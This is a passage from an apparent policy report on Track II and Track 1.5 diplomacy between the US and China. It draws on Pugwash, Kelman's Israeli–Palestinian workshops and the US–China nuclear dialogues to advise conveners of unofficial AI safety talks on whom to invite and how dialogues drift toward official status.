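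Eaton was a friend of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and readily told American newspapers so. He also held his own retreats at the lodge, and neither he nor the press distinguished them clearly from the scientists' conferences. In 1960 he received the Lenin Peace Prize, a Soviet award. Open Philanthropy reports that his Soviet connections led anticommunists to attack the group.

The break came that September, when a news agency quoted Eaton as saying that the next conference would be in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Three leading American members replied in a public letter that Eaton had never decided what the conferences discussed and that in future he could attend only as a guest. They said they had accepted a Soviet invitation because all the earlier conferences had been in the West. *Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the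 clash of internationalisms* also treats the quarrel as an ideological clash between different ideas of international cooperation.

It is less clear that Eaton's reputation kept American officials away. Sachse finds that the strongest reaction to his remark came from American scientists, not the government. Paul Geren of the State Department had attended one of Eaton's retreats in 1956, before the scientists' first conference. Officials did have reasons to be careful. The staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee's internal security subcommittee wrote a study of the conferences, *The Pugwash Conferences*, and Founders Pledge quotes a Reagan administration official calling people from Pugwash "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse". Such suspicion may well have kept some officials away, but there is much better evidence that the scientists feared for their own reputations.

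The American and British leaders tried to invite Western scientists from both the left and the right, including some with ties to the political establishment. According to Kraft and Sachse, this made the group look more neutral and could give it contacts in government. Eric Burhop, a left-wing physicist who had helped organize the first conference, stepped back because he feared that his politics would harm the group's reputation.

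### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together AI scientists and governance specialists from China, the West and elsewhere. The first took place in England in October 2023. The second, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a joint statement on "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, such as copying or improving themselves without human approval.

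Several signatories of the Beijing statement were government advisers, including Xue Lan, who chaired the national expert committee, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who was a member of it. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, was leading an international report on AI safety that the British government had commissioned. Guest and Williams note that other signatories came from companies. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-funded developer, helped host the meeting.

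The group was therefore only partly independent, although many of its Western members were professors without a government post. It resembled Pugwash in that some of the Chinese participants could take their conclusions straight to a body that advises their government. Bengio's work gave the group a link to the British government. None of these three posts offered a direct link to the US government, so a convener who wanted the statement to reach American officials would have needed another participant to deliver it.

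The statement's effect is hard to establish. The organizers said that the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials at a meeting in Beijing. This is a good sign of access, but the account comes from the organizers and doesn't show that any official acted on the advice. Founders Pledge, which recommends funding the organization behind these dialogues, argues that joint public statements may put more pressure on governments and calm fears that one country is trying to trick the other into slowing down. Governments were already discussing similar risks at their own summits by then, so similar language in a later official document would not prove that the wording came from the scientists.

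### Dependence on funders and employers

An expert with no government post may still depend on a funder or employer. Guest and colleagues recommend seeking non-partisan funding for AI safety dialogues, and Founders Pledge suggests funders from neutral countries, or several funders together. A university or laboratory may refuse to let its staff attend for fear that they will pass technical knowledge to a rival. Guest and Williams add that AI companies may worry about employees revealing what they have achieved internally. The employee who attends may be the one the company trusts to say least. She may also favour a safety rule that her employer already meets and its competitors don't. These ties don't disqualify anyone, but besides asking the usual questions about pay and permission, the convener should ask what the employer would gain from her proposals and share the answer with both delegations.

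### Arranging who will receive the report

Conveners can make up for an expert's lack of access by arranging before the meeting who will receive her report. Founders Pledge tells funders to check that conveners have such a plan, which might include trips to Washington, round tables or private briefings. In its experience, a dialogue session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000, including briefings before and after, so the extra expense is probably small.

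Sending a document to a government does not ensure that its leaders will read it. Royon's office sent the proceedings of the early Pugwash conferences, usually several hundred pages long, to heads of state or government, but few of them probably read much. By contrast, Topchiev's 1957 report went to a body that was expecting it.

For an AI dialogue, the convener could ask an official who prepares the government talks what they would most like to know. The official might want to know whether Chinese companies test their models for the ability to break into computer networks, and what they do when a model fails the test. The expert then knows what to listen for and has an appointment to report back the week after she returns. The official can also tell her which of her proposals the government has already rejected, and why. If no official will promise a meeting, a retired official on the same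 delegation may be able to arrange one and go with her.

Officials can reasonably tell an expert what they would like to learn, but an expert who agrees to raise a particular proposal for them is no longer independent. She can still attend, as long as the convener doesn't introduce her as independent.

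## Inviting people likely to hold office later

Some participants have little access when a convener invites them but may gain a good deal within a few years. A doctoral student who studies how AI models fail could be advising a minister by 2032, and a former Pentagon appointee could return to government under the next president. A convener invites these future influentials partly for the jobs they may hold later. Most will not get such jobs, and those who do may take years to reach them.

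Much of what conveners know about this approach comes from Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard. From 1971 until 2013 he brought Israelis and Palestinians together for private "problem-solving workshops", a method he adapted from John Burton, a former Australian diplomat. Kelman described the work in two articles for a journal issue in the series *Pioneers in Peace Psychology*, edited by Wessells, McKay and Roe (2010). By then he had helped run about 80 workshops and related events.

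### Whom Kelman invited

A typical workshop had three to six people from each side and two to four facilitators. Each side first met the facilitators separately for four or five hours, and then everyone met together for about two and a half days. Kelman invited members of parliament, leading figures in political parties, former ministers, officers and diplomats, journalists, and academics who also wrote for newspapers. He wanted people close to the political centre of their own society who would consider a negotiated solution and sit with the other side as equals.

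Kelman rarely invited serving officials. He wanted to change how participants understood the conflict and to get their new ideas into politics at home. He thought officials had the access needed for the second aim but could not speak candidly enough for the first, so he looked for people with influence but no office. He told Nicholasen (*In Conversation with Herbert C. Kelman*) that someone from a foreign ministry would always have to worry that others might take a remark as policy.

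Some of the academics he invited had already served in government or advised it, and he expected them to do so again. He called younger people who seemed likely to gain influence "pre-influentials." His first workshop, in 1971, was for young scholars. One of its Israeli students, Daniel Ben-Simon, later won a seat in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and a Palestinian participant later managed Jordan's national archives, according to Tibon (2017), a journalist at the Israeli newspaper Haaretz.

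Most of Kelman's guests, however, already had influence when he invited them. His results are therefore better evidence about inviting a well-known columnist or a former minister than about inviting a promising student.

### What his participants did next

In the autumn of 1990 Kelman and his colleague Nadim Rouhana started their first workshop that met repeatedly with the same group. The Gulf crisis and the war that followed had damaged trust between the two sides, and the group spent most of its first two meetings repairing it. At the third, in August 1991, the members began working out shared approaches to some of the harder issues.

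Official Arab–Israeli negotiations opened in Madrid that autumn and continued in Washington. Four of the six Palestinian members of the workshop joined the official negotiating team. A year later the Labor Party took power in Israel, and several Israeli members received high posts in the new administration.

Few conveners can expect four out of six participants to become negotiators, and the circumstances were unusual. The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which led the Palestinian national movement, could not take part in the official talks. The Palestinian delegation therefore had to come from outside it, and consisted mostly of residents of the occupied territories, the sort of people Kelman had been inviting. Governments normally have their own diplomats to send, as the US and China do, so a convener of US–China talks on AI can't assume that a professor will become a negotiator.

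Kelman's experience with Boutros Boutros-Ghali shows how quickly a participant in unofficial talks can reach high office. In 1976, when Boutros-Ghali was a professor at Cairo University, the two men organized a three-day round table in Cairo on how Arabs and Israelis saw each other. When Kelman met him again in late 1977, Boutros-Ghali was minister of state for foreign affairs. He was also acting foreign minister, because the minister had resigned over President Anwar Sadat's decision to visit Jerusalem.

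Kelman came to see the round table as part of a rethinking of relations with Israel that Egyptian leaders, including Boutros-Ghali, had already begun. He did not conclude that it had changed Boutros-Ghali's mind. If Kelman was right, Boutros-Ghali's attendance was more a result of the views he already held as a professor than a cause of those he later held as a minister.

Kelman claimed three contributions to the Oslo Accord of 1993, in which Israel and the PLO recognized each other:

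- The workshops prepared a cadre of people who knew how to talk to the other side and could negotiate productively.
- Participants brought ideas into political debate at home, for example that each side had somebody to negotiate with and that two states were a possible outcome.
- The workshops, with many other efforts, helped to create a political atmosphere that favoured negotiation.

Kelman called the role "modest but not insignificant" and admitted that he had no systematic evidence for it. The evidence for the cadre is the most concrete, because anyone can check who sat on a negotiating team. But the four Palestinians were appointed to the Washington talks, and a separate, secret channel in Norway produced the accord. Kelman writes that many people from his earlier workshops took part in the discussions and negotiations that led up to the accord, but he doesn't say what each did.

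### Kissinger at Pugwash

Henry Kissinger, who attended several Pugwash meetings in the 1960s, is probably the most famous person to go from an unofficial dialogue to high office. He was then a Harvard professor and a consultant to the American government, so he would count as a government adviser in this report. Conveners like to mention him, but Pugwash had less effect on his best-known policy, the opening to China, than people might assume from his fame.

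Chinese scientists had stopped attending Pugwash by 1967, so Kissinger heard about China there from other people. That year the Czech Antonín Šnejdárek told him of Moscow's fears about China. This was useful because it suggested that an opening to China would also give the United States some leverage over the Soviet Union.

But Richard Nixon, not Kissinger, made the decision to approach China. In October 1967, while out of office, Nixon argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States could not leave China isolated for ever. He became president in January 1969, and within two weeks he told Kissinger, his new national security adviser, to encourage the impression that the administration was exploring better relations with Beijing. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border that March, which gave Beijing its own reason to respond. The policy would probably have gone ahead even if Kissinger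 had never met Šnejdárek.

Kissinger may have learned more about method through Pugwash. In the summer of 1967, two Frenchmen carried an American message to Hanoi. They were Herbert Marcovitch, a biologist Kissinger knew through Pugwash, and Raymond Aubrac, an old friend of Ho Chi Minh. Kissinger passed messages between them and Washington for several months. The effort failed, but it gave him practice with deniable intermediaries. He later relied on Pakistan to carry messages to Beijing before his secret trip there in 1971.

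Kissinger's career also shows how hard it is to predict who will take office. He had spent years advising Nelson Rockefeller, Nixon's rival for the Republican nomination, so a convener in early 1968 who expected Nixon to win might well have decided not to invite Kissinger.

### Former appointees who come back

A new American president fills about 4,000 political posts, often with people who worked for the last president of the same party. A former appointee who has lost all access may therefore be more likely to hold office later than someone who still has a little. Founders Pledge lists "hedging against political change" among the possible uses of unofficial dialogues, and inviting people from the party out of power is one way to do this.

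Elbridge Colby was a deputy assistant secretary of defence in the first Trump administration, worked at think tanks while Biden was president, and returned in 2025 as under secretary for policy. Colin Kahl held the same post under Biden after serving in the Obama administration. In 2022, a convener who wanted to meet the next under secretary would have had to look among Republicans, who at the time could do little to help anyone reach the Pentagon.

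Conveners who judge guests only by their present access rarely have a reason to invite people likely to hold office later. For each American under consideration, it therefore makes sense to record separate judgements of whom the person can reach now and whom they could reach if the other party were in power.

A returning appointee also remembers earlier talks, which matters because new administrations tend to discard their predecessors' work. Someone who attended several rounds of an AI dialogue while out of office will know what Chinese colleagues mean by terms such as "loss of control", which definitions the two sides argued over, and which Chinese participants could speak with some freedom.

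The best-known American members of the AI dialogues don't yet show whether inviting likely future officials works, because Kahl and Jack Shanahan both joined after leaving government. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began in October 2019, which is long enough ago for a proper check. Its first American members have had two changes of administration in which to take a government post. Brookings could compare the jobs they had when they joined with the jobs they have had since, and Tsinghua could do the same for its own members.

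### Estimating the chances

A rough calculation can show whether any member of a delegation is likely to hold office later. Suppose each side sends six people, and each person has a 15 per cent chance of getting a relevant post within six years. These figures are assumptions.

Each person then has an 85 per cent chance of not getting a post. If one person's success doesn't affect anyone else's chances, the chance that all six miss out is 0.85⁶, or 0.377. The chance that at least one gets a post is 1 − 0.377, or about 62 per cent. The chance that both sides have someone in office is 0.623 × 0.623, or about 39 per cent.

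The Americans' chances of holding office are linked, because they depend on who wins elections. Suppose all six Americans belong to one party, which has a 50 per cent chance of governing for the whole period. Each has a 30 per cent chance of a post if it governs and none if it doesn't. Each person's chance is still 15 per cent, but the chance that at least one of them gets a post falls, because in half of all cases the party is out of power and nobody does. A delegation with three people from each party avoids this problem. The table keeps the Chinese side at 62 per cent throughout.

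| American delegation | At least one American in a post | At least one on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Six people whose chances do not depend on party | 1 − 0.85⁶ = 62% | 39% |
| Six people from one party | ½ × (1 − 0.7⁶) = 44% | 27% |
| Three people from each party | 1 − 0.7³ = 66% | 41% |

The mixed delegation does slightly better than the first one because three of its members always belong to the governing party. But the table probably exaggerates the disadvantage of choosing one party. Any six-year period includes at least one presidential inauguration, so a party that is out of power at the start may be in power before the end.

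Six Chinese scholars from one institute may depend on the same patron. If they all gained office or all missed out together, the chance of having at least one in office would be only 15 per cent, the same as for one scholar alone. Choosing people from several institutions reduces this risk.

The result depends most on the assumed 15 per cent. For AI researchers who have shown no interest in government, 5 per cent may be closer. With that figure on both sides, the chance that at least one participant takes a post is 26 per cent for each side and 7 per cent for both. The Chinese figure also depends on which posts count as relevant. Chinese ministries promote mostly from within, so a professor is more likely to join an expert committee, as Xue Lan did, than to become a department head. A convener should write down which posts count before the first meeting, because otherwise almost any later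 promotion will look like a success.

These odds are too low to justify a dialogue on their own. At the usual $100,000 to $300,000 a session, meeting twice a year for six years would cost $1.2 million to $3.6 million for a 39 per cent chance under fairly generous assumptions. But if a meeting is worth holding anyway, the odds are good enough to influence who gets the last two seats.

### Young-leader schemes

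Some conveners bring younger people to a dialogue without making them full participants. Four members of Pacific Forum's Young Leaders programme attended a US–China dialogue on nuclear weapons in Beijing in February 2015, according to *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2015). Pacific Forum, a research organization in Honolulu, convened the dialogue with a Chinese foundation set up by military officers who had retired or were on leave. Some 80 experts, officials, officers and observers also came, all in a private capacity.

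Because this was the ninth round, the four could hear positions that Chinese participants had held for years. The Chinese said that conditions were not ripe for a fuller official dialogue on nuclear issues, and that one looked impossible if it required China to reveal the size of its arsenal. The Americans warned that the lack of official talks was causing frustration in Washington. A future official who has heard this argument in person should be less surprised to hear it in official negotiations.

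She is less likely to have made useful contacts. Four young people among 80 senior ones may spend two days listening and never speak to a Chinese participant of their own age. If only the American convener has such a scheme, only the American side will have its graduates in office ten years later. It would be better to bring the same number from each country and give them their own session, perhaps one where they play the officials in an invented AI accident. Because one conversation at the age of 28 is easy to forget, they could meet again the following year.

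Kelman included young people in another way, by having students from his graduate seminar join some workshops as apprentice facilitators. This sometimes made a team of 25. Only five of the team sat at the table at any time, and the others watched from the next room through a one-way mirror, with the participants' knowledge. All of them had to keep what they heard confidential. The students learned how the method worked without taking seats from Israelis and Palestinians. A small AI dialogue might be able to do something similar, though a mirror would probably alarm participants who already suspect spying.

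From 1951 Kissinger directed the Harvard International Seminar, which brought promising foreigners to the university each summer. Yasuhiro Nakasone was already a member of Japan's parliament when he attended in 1953, and he became prime minister nearly thirty years later. The Central Intelligence Agency paid some of the seminar's costs through foundations, which was awkward for foreign guests once it became known. A young Chinese participant in an AI dialogue would have much more to lose from such a disclosure, so a convener should name every funder in the invitation.

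### Would they have risen anyway?

Most participants who later held high office would have done so without the talks. Conveners choose people who are already doing well, so a list of former participants in high office shows mainly that the convener is a good judge of talent. The members of parliament and former ministers Kelman invited, for example, didn't need his help to advance.

But a convener has to show that someone who reached office understood the other side better than she would have without the dialogue, rather than that the dialogue helped her career. This is harder to establish than a job title. Çuhadar and Dayton (2012), in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, a study of 79 Israeli–Palestinian projects, note that practitioners have yet to validate their ideas about how such insights reach politics. Conveners could compare participants with people who accepted an invitation but missed the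 meeting for an ordinary reason, such as illness or a clash of dates, since the absentees were probably about as promising as those who came. The numbers would be tiny, but several conveners could pool their records.

A funder who receives a list of successful former participants can ask how many people attended in total and how many never held office. Kelman's student who entered the Knesset, for example, is a less impressive success given that the workshops ran for decades.

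### Harm to a participant's career

Contact with a rival can damage the career that the convener is counting on. In the early years, Kelman's participants took political risks and sometimes legal or physical ones. Israeli law restricted meetings with PLO members, so he once held a symposium in public to comply. Most of the Palestinians also wanted to be sure that nobody would accuse them of trying to replace the PLO. Kelman went to see its chairman, Yasser Arafat, partly because he hoped Arafat would approve when Palestinians asked whether they could attend.

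The risks for an American in an AI dialogue are milder, but a senator may still ask a nominee why she spent four weekends with people from a Chinese military academy. She can answer much more easily with a letter from the convener listing the dates, subjects, funders and people she met, and she should keep a copy for years. The names will need careful handling if the convener promised not to reveal who came.

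A Chinese participant's official permission should cover each meeting, because permission given when relations were good may not protect anyone after they have soured.

A convener can't promise complete secrecy. Egyptians taped the Cairo round table of 1976, and a journal that Boutros-Ghali edited published the proceedings in Arabic. Kelman learned of this about a year later. It is safer to tell younger guests that their names may become public and let them decide whether to attend. Some will refuse, and those with the best prospects may be the most likely to, since they have the most to lose.

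Participants can also lose credibility at home by becoming too friendly with the other side. Kelman wanted them to trust each other as people who sincerely sought a settlement for their own reasons, and thought any coalition between them should remain "uneasy". A young American who comes back from Beijing repeating Chinese arguments about chip controls has probably ruined her chances of working on those controls.

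### What lasts after someone takes office

People's opinions often change when they take office. They see secret information, receive instructions, work with colleagues who disagree with them and have to defend decisions they didn't make. A professor who favoured joint testing of AI models may oppose it as an official because she has learned how much the tests would reveal. Several members of Kelman's workshop also left when they received official posts, and he had to replace them.

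A convener therefore shouldn't count on people likely to hold office later to keep their views, and should never ask them to promise anything. Their knowledge of the other side is likely to last longer. Kelman said that a workshop had succeeded if participants left with a better grasp of the other side's concerns and their own priorities, even if they had agreed on nothing. An official who knows why Chinese negotiators treat a question about computing centres as a request for targets can still use this after she changes her mind about inspections.

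An official who knows what the other side fears can also exploit those fears, and a convener can't prevent this.

Participants can lose what they learned in a dialogue. Kelman wrote that Israelis and Palestinians "dramatically unlearned" a quarter of a century of lessons after the Camp David summit failed in 2000 and violence resumed. He was describing whole societies, not the people he had invited, but officials work within the same public mood. When a former participant takes office, her first weeks are a good time for a reminder, before her colleagues shape her views. The convener can send her two pages with the terms the dialogue defined, the questions it left open, and the names of the people on both sides who worked on them.

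## Handling a Track II meeting that is becoming Track 1.5

A participant who takes a government post may want to stay in an unofficial dialogue. If the convener agrees, a Track II meeting gains a serving official and becomes Track 1.5, often before anyone has considered whether it should. One official rarely changes much, but others may follow, and within a few years a discussion among professors can turn into a meeting of two government delegations whose members say they speak only for themselves.

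### How the change happens

A Track II meeting can become Track 1.5 because it is succeeding. Officials from one agency hear that the dialogue is useful and ask to attend, and then another agency asks for a seat so that it doesn't have to rely on the first agency's notes. Conveners find these requests hard to refuse, since they have usually spent years trying to interest officials.

Government funding can also gradually turn a Track II meeting into a Track 1.5 one. Officials who fund a dialogue may want to attend it, suggest topics or read the report before anyone else. Even if they don't insist, a convener whose grant comes up for renewal every year will take their wishes into account.

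A meeting can also become more official with no change to the guest list. Suppose a ministry briefs its country's delegates the week before, and they all arrive with the same points to make. The meeting is still Track II, but the other side now hears a government's position from people who can't change it.

An official channel on the same subject can also draw an unofficial group closer to government. The officials who run the channel may want the group to test a proposal, or to avoid a subject until the officials have settled it. Some of the group's members may start advising their government's delegation, and then they have to be careful what they say to the other side.

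### Is there a line between the tracks?

Specialists don't agree on where Track II ends. Wheeler (2014), in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, finds no firm rule and notes that people sometimes still say Track II when a few officials attend in an unofficial capacity. Asian usage is looser. Rüland (2002) describes track two in the Asia-Pacific as bringing think-tank experts together with diplomats, military officers and politicians who attend unofficially. By that description, a meeting is still track two if a military officer joins it unofficially.

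In *The Autonomy Dilemma of Track 2 Diplomacy in Southeast Asia*, Herman Kraft (2000) traces "track one and a half" to Paul Dibb, who used it for an unofficial workshop in Canberra in November 1994 where most participants worked for governments or armed forces. Other writers used the term for unofficial meetings whose agenda officials had set. In the subtitle of *Non-official diplomacy in Southeast Asia*, Tan (2005) asks whether such diplomacy is "civil society" or "civil service".

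The number of officials at a meeting is separate from how far governments steer the discussion. Many practitioners think of the tracks as a spectrum, which is reasonable, but a single scale mixes up the two. Six professors with government instructions may influence a meeting more than one silent observer from a ministry. A convener can judge attendance by counting the officials on the guest list, and government steering by asking who pays, who chooses the topics and who reads the draft report.

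Even if Track II and Track 1.5 are points on a spectrum, organisers still need to distinguish between them. Guests have to know before they accept whether a serving official will be there, because it affects what they can say and sometimes whose permission they need.

### The US–China strategic nuclear dialogues

The best-documented case began as an American government project. In the early 2000s there was no reliable contact between the American and Chinese armed forces. In 2002 activists published what they said was a secret American review of nuclear policy, and China objected to being on the list of countries for which the United States prepared nuclear targets. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that deals with weapons of mass destruction, then started paying for unofficial talks.

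The first round took place in Beijing in 2004. According to *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020), the Americans wanted to learn what China sought and feared, and to prepare the ground for official talks. Three American research organizations, including RAND, ran the early rounds, and Pacific Forum later took over with the Naval Postgraduate School. The Chinese partners were the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, which had ties to the army, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which had ties to the Foreign Ministry. Rounds later alternated between Beijing and Hawaii.

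A few officials attended from the start, when people described the talks as Track II. By 2014, Wheeler thought Track 1.5 fitted better because many more officials were coming. The American organizers consulted the Defense and State Departments beforehand about timing, subjects and the messages Washington wanted to convey. Afterwards they briefed offices in Washington and the military commands responsible for the Pacific and for nuclear weapons. Chinese participants told the Americans that they also held coordination sessions.

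The Chinese officers with the most relevant jobs were the last to join. The army's missile force, then called the Second Artillery and now the Rocket Force, sent nobody to the first few rounds. From the late 2000s its representatives sat against the back wall and rarely spoke. Later they moved to the conference table, and some presented papers, first retired officers and then serving ones.

The participant list for the February 2015 round in Beijing shows how official the dialogue had become. Of the 15 American full participants, five worked for the State Department, the Joint Staff, Strategic Command or the agency funding the dialogue, and two more worked at military universities. The Chinese list includes a division chief from the Foreign Ministry and the head of the Defence Ministry's arms control bureau. None of the 21 people on it has a title from the Second Artillery, China's missile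 force, though its officers may have attended as observers or under other titles.

Attendance seems to have halved by March 2017, but that round isn't comparable because it took place in Washington instead of Beijing. Cossa (2017, *In Search of Organizing Principle*) explains that the location changed partly because a new American administration had just taken office and partly because it was a sensitive political time in China.

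The Americans kept asking for official nuclear talks. A presidential summit in 2006 produced a promise of talks, but they never took place. In 2010 Washington offered China a detailed briefing on its new nuclear policy, but only through an official channel, and China declined. After Barack Obama and Xi met at Sunnylands in California in 2013, many Chinese participants said they would recommend official talks, and the organizers were ready to draft an agenda, but Beijing still refused.

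Chinese participants then began to argue that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were going well. Cossa and colleagues report that in 2015 some senior Chinese participants doubted that officials could examine the issues in as much depth, and called the existing dialogue "richer". The Americans replied that the unofficial dialogue could only supplement official talks, and warned that Washington might stop supporting it.

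In late summer 2018 the Chinese side said it wasn't ready to host that autumn's round. The Chinese participants at the Hawaii round in May 2019 were more junior, and none came from the Rocket Force, possibly because of American sanctions or problems with customs and immigration. China then did not commit to a Beijing round for 2019, and the American sponsor gave it until March 2020 to offer a new date. China offered none, and the dialogue stopped.

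A Reuters article carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024), gives a shorter explanation, that the dialogue stalled after the Trump administration pulled its funding in 2019. Both accounts can be true, because the sponsor was a Pentagon agency, but they differ over who was responsible. David Santoro and Robert Gromoll had some reason to stress China's part. Santoro helped organize the dialogue, Gromoll attended it as a State Department official, and the agency that funded the dialogue also paid for their paper. But they give the sequence of cancelled meetings in detail, and the Reuters article leaves it out.

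Stopping the dialogue did not bring official talks any sooner. The governments held one brief round of official nuclear arms talks in November 2023, without result. So the Track 1.5 dialogue was probably never Beijing's main reason for refusing official talks. Chinese participants had given other reasons, such as wanting to keep the size of China's arsenal secret.

In March 2024 Santoro brought the two sides together again for two days in a Shanghai hotel. About half a dozen former officials and scholars came from the United States. The Chinese delegation consisted of scholars and analysts, several of them former army officers. The State Department knew about the meeting but did not take part, so the dialogue, which had drifted into Track 1.5, returned to something like Track II. Some of the Chinese analysts may still have worked for institutes that belong to a ministry.

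| Round | Attendance | Serving officials | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, November 2013 | About 85 | Yes | Wheeler |
| Beijing, February 2015 | About 80 | Yes, on both sides | Cossa and colleagues |
| Washington, March 2017 | More than 40 | Yes | Cossa |
| Hawaii, May 2019 | Not given | No Rocket Force officers | Santoro and Gromoll |
| Shanghai, March 2024 | About six Americans, Chinese number not given | None reported | Dawn |

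### What participants said with and without serving officials

The early rounds were the stiffest, even though few officials came and the missile force sent nobody, which counts against the idea that serving officials make a discussion more guarded. Chinese participants read out prepared points, especially on Taiwan, and the two sides spent four or five years agreeing on basic concepts. Chinese participants disliked the word "deterrence", for example, because to them it suggested blackmail.

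After three to five years, many of the regular participants knew each other well enough to talk more freely. From the late 2000s, Chinese participants regularly disagreed with one another in front of the Americans. According to the American report on the June 2011 round in Hawaii, which Wheeler quotes, the Chinese referred to internal debates far more than at any earlier meeting. In 2017, with officials and officers present, a Chinese participant suggested that Xi might try to make Taiwan part of his legacy.

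Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, reports that the talks first became more substantive, and that their success then attracted more senior people, including Chinese officers who dealt with nuclear weapons. The officers therefore probably did not cause this openness, though their arrival didn't stop the others from talking.

It is harder to say what the officers added. Santoro and Gromoll say that the officers' papers and remarks gave valuable insights into the missile force's strategy and operations, but give few details. Wheeler thought that the talks improved American understanding only modestly and slowly, and that China was reluctant to send its best-connected strategists. Americans told him that their Chinese counterparts avoided anything operational. He does describe one useful lesson, from Chinese presentations explaining that a new American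 missile interceptor, the SM-3, could threaten China's ability to retaliate if ships carried it near the American coast. Most of the Americans had not considered this, because the navy doesn't normally station such ships there.

None of these authors is a complete outsider. Wheeler's institute helped run the early rounds in Beijing, and several people who read his draft had taken part in the talks. There is no comparable Chinese assessment.

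The absence of serving officials did not obviously make the 2024 meeting franker. The Chinese delegates said that their nuclear policy had not changed and that the Americans were exaggerating, but gave no specifics about the growth of China's arsenal. They were more direct about Taiwan, saying that China could win a conventional war there without using nuclear weapons. This was the first of these meetings in five years to discuss nuclear weapons in detail, and the first rounds in the 2000s had also been stiff.

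China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and remarks about that promise allow a rough comparison of how frankly people spoke. In September 2012 an American group, mostly think-tank and university specialists, held separate talks in Beijing with Chinese analysts and officials. One Chinese participant hinted that the promise might have conditions, and another said that Americans might not like the answer if they pressed for clarity. At the 2015 round, with officials from both governments present, a Chinese speaker said that Beijing could abandon the promise but probably wouldn't. In 2024 the delegates said that it still stood. These are a few remarks from different years, but they don't suggest that people were franker when officials stayed away.

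Serving officials also didn't bring official talks closer. One Chinese participant said in the mid-2010s that Beijing "was not listening to us", meaning its experts. In 2017 others explained that China's arms control specialists were few and had little influence on foreign policy. Santoro concludes that nobody can tell whether the dialogues moved governments towards official talks or were only "talk shops".

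Commenting on the Shanghai meeting in June 2024, a State Department spokesperson told Reuters that unofficial talks could be "beneficial" but could not replace negotiations whose participants must "speak authoritatively on issues that are often highly compartmentalised" within the Chinese government. Chinese offices keep nuclear information from one another, so a retired officer may not know what another part of the army is planning. Inviting serving officials solves only part of this problem, because they may know more but still can't speak with authority if they attend in a private capacity. The remark therefore supports holding official talks, but offers little guidance on whom to invite to unofficial ones.

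### The autonomy dilemma

Founders Pledge argues that useful Track II is already close to Track 1.5, because a dialogue has to reach officials to have any effect. It therefore advises against funding dialogues that have no ties to government. A convener who accepts this argument has no reason to see the arrival of officials as a problem in itself.

Herman Kraft, who studied unofficial diplomacy in Southeast Asia, argued that close ties to governments give a group privileged information and a chance to influence policy, but also make it less willing to criticize them. He called this the "autonomy dilemma".

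His main example is a network of policy institutes from Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) countries. The institutes consulted the region's foreign ministers every year, and their recommendation helped create the ASEAN Regional Forum, the official body for security talks. But some of the network's newer members were government agencies. In 1997, Hun Sen seized full power in Cambodia shortly before the country was due to join ASEAN. Some members of the network drafted a critical statement, but others objected that it would interfere in another country's affairs. The network never issued the statement, though copies reached some foreign ministers.

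China's entry into the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific, a larger unofficial body, is a similar case. The founders wanted a safe place to discuss issues such as Taiwan with China. China agreed to join only if the council never discussed Taiwan and allowed no Taiwanese member committee, and the council accepted.

Others in the region noticed that officials' private capacity could mean little. Brian Job, in *Track 2 Diplomacy* (2003), quotes a regular participant in the council's meetings as saying that officials who begin with "this is my personal view" always go on to repeat the government's position. When one doesn't, the participant added, "it causes some confusion".

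Kraft expected unofficial groups to become less important as a source of new ideas. In a 2009 postscript, he found that the ties had some benefits. Official working groups were giving the council's reports a prominent place at their meetings, and in 2007 Indonesian officials had suggested holding official and unofficial meetings back to back. He wondered whether unofficial groups had to live with the dilemma.

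Kraft and Founders Pledge disagree less than they seem to. Kraft also studied meetings that activist organizations held independently of governments, and admitted that participants could speak freely but rarely had an audience able to act. Founders Pledge could cite that as evidence for its own advice. They differ over whether an independent group is worth having when no official is listening. A funder who wants a message delivered this year will probably think it isn't. But someone has to be able to say that both governments are wrong, and a group that depends on their approval may not.

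The US–China nuclear dialogues offer evidence for both sides of the argument. Officials took the results seriously because they had commissioned them, as Founders Pledge would expect. But the dialogue depended almost entirely on one government's money, and it stopped when that government lost patience. Participants were free to discuss difficult subjects but had little say over whether the dialogue continued. Rival delegations may also be less likely than friendly neighbours to suppress criticism of each other. The greater danger for them is that each becomes unwilling to criticize its own government.

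### What the official AI dialogue has changed

The official AI dialogue that began in September 2026 is too new to have had a clear effect on the unofficial talks. There is little public sign so far that its officials are joining them, or that any have closed because of it. If anything, the participants who complained to KPBS wanted more official interest.

Experience in Asia suggests that official talks need not crowd out unofficial ones. A 2009 postscript to Job's chapter reports that official meetings on Asia-Pacific security rose about tenfold between 1999 and 2006, and unofficial meetings about sevenfold. The figures are rough because the people who kept the list of meetings changed how they counted, but both kinds clearly grew.

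An unofficial group is more at risk when official talks take over its subject. Hasjim Djalal, an Indonesian ambassador, started unofficial workshops on the South China Sea in 1990, when the countries claiming parts of it had few other places to discuss it. Taylor and Milner, in *Track 2: Developments and Prospects*, say that the reason for the workshops became less obvious as governments found ways to talk officially. An AI dialogue that mainly discusses how to report incidents could now face the same problem. A dialogue that studies why models fail is in less danger, because an official session held within trade consultations has little time for that subject.

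Conveners should be slow to give up a subject, though, because official channels often stall. The Geneva AI talks of 2024 had no follow-up for two years. The official nuclear talks of November 2023 had also stalled by the time the Shanghai group met, only four months later.

Either government could also adapt the Chinese argument about nuclear talks and point to a busy Track 1.5 dialogue on AI as a reason to keep the official sessions short. A convener can weaken this argument by saying in each report which questions only governments can settle.

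### Signs to watch for

Conveners tend to notice the change late because each step is small. Keeping a few records from the first meeting onward makes the change easier to see.

- **Guest list.** Count the serving officials and officers at every round, including observers and people in the back row. The total matters less than the trend, and one side may be changing faster than the other.
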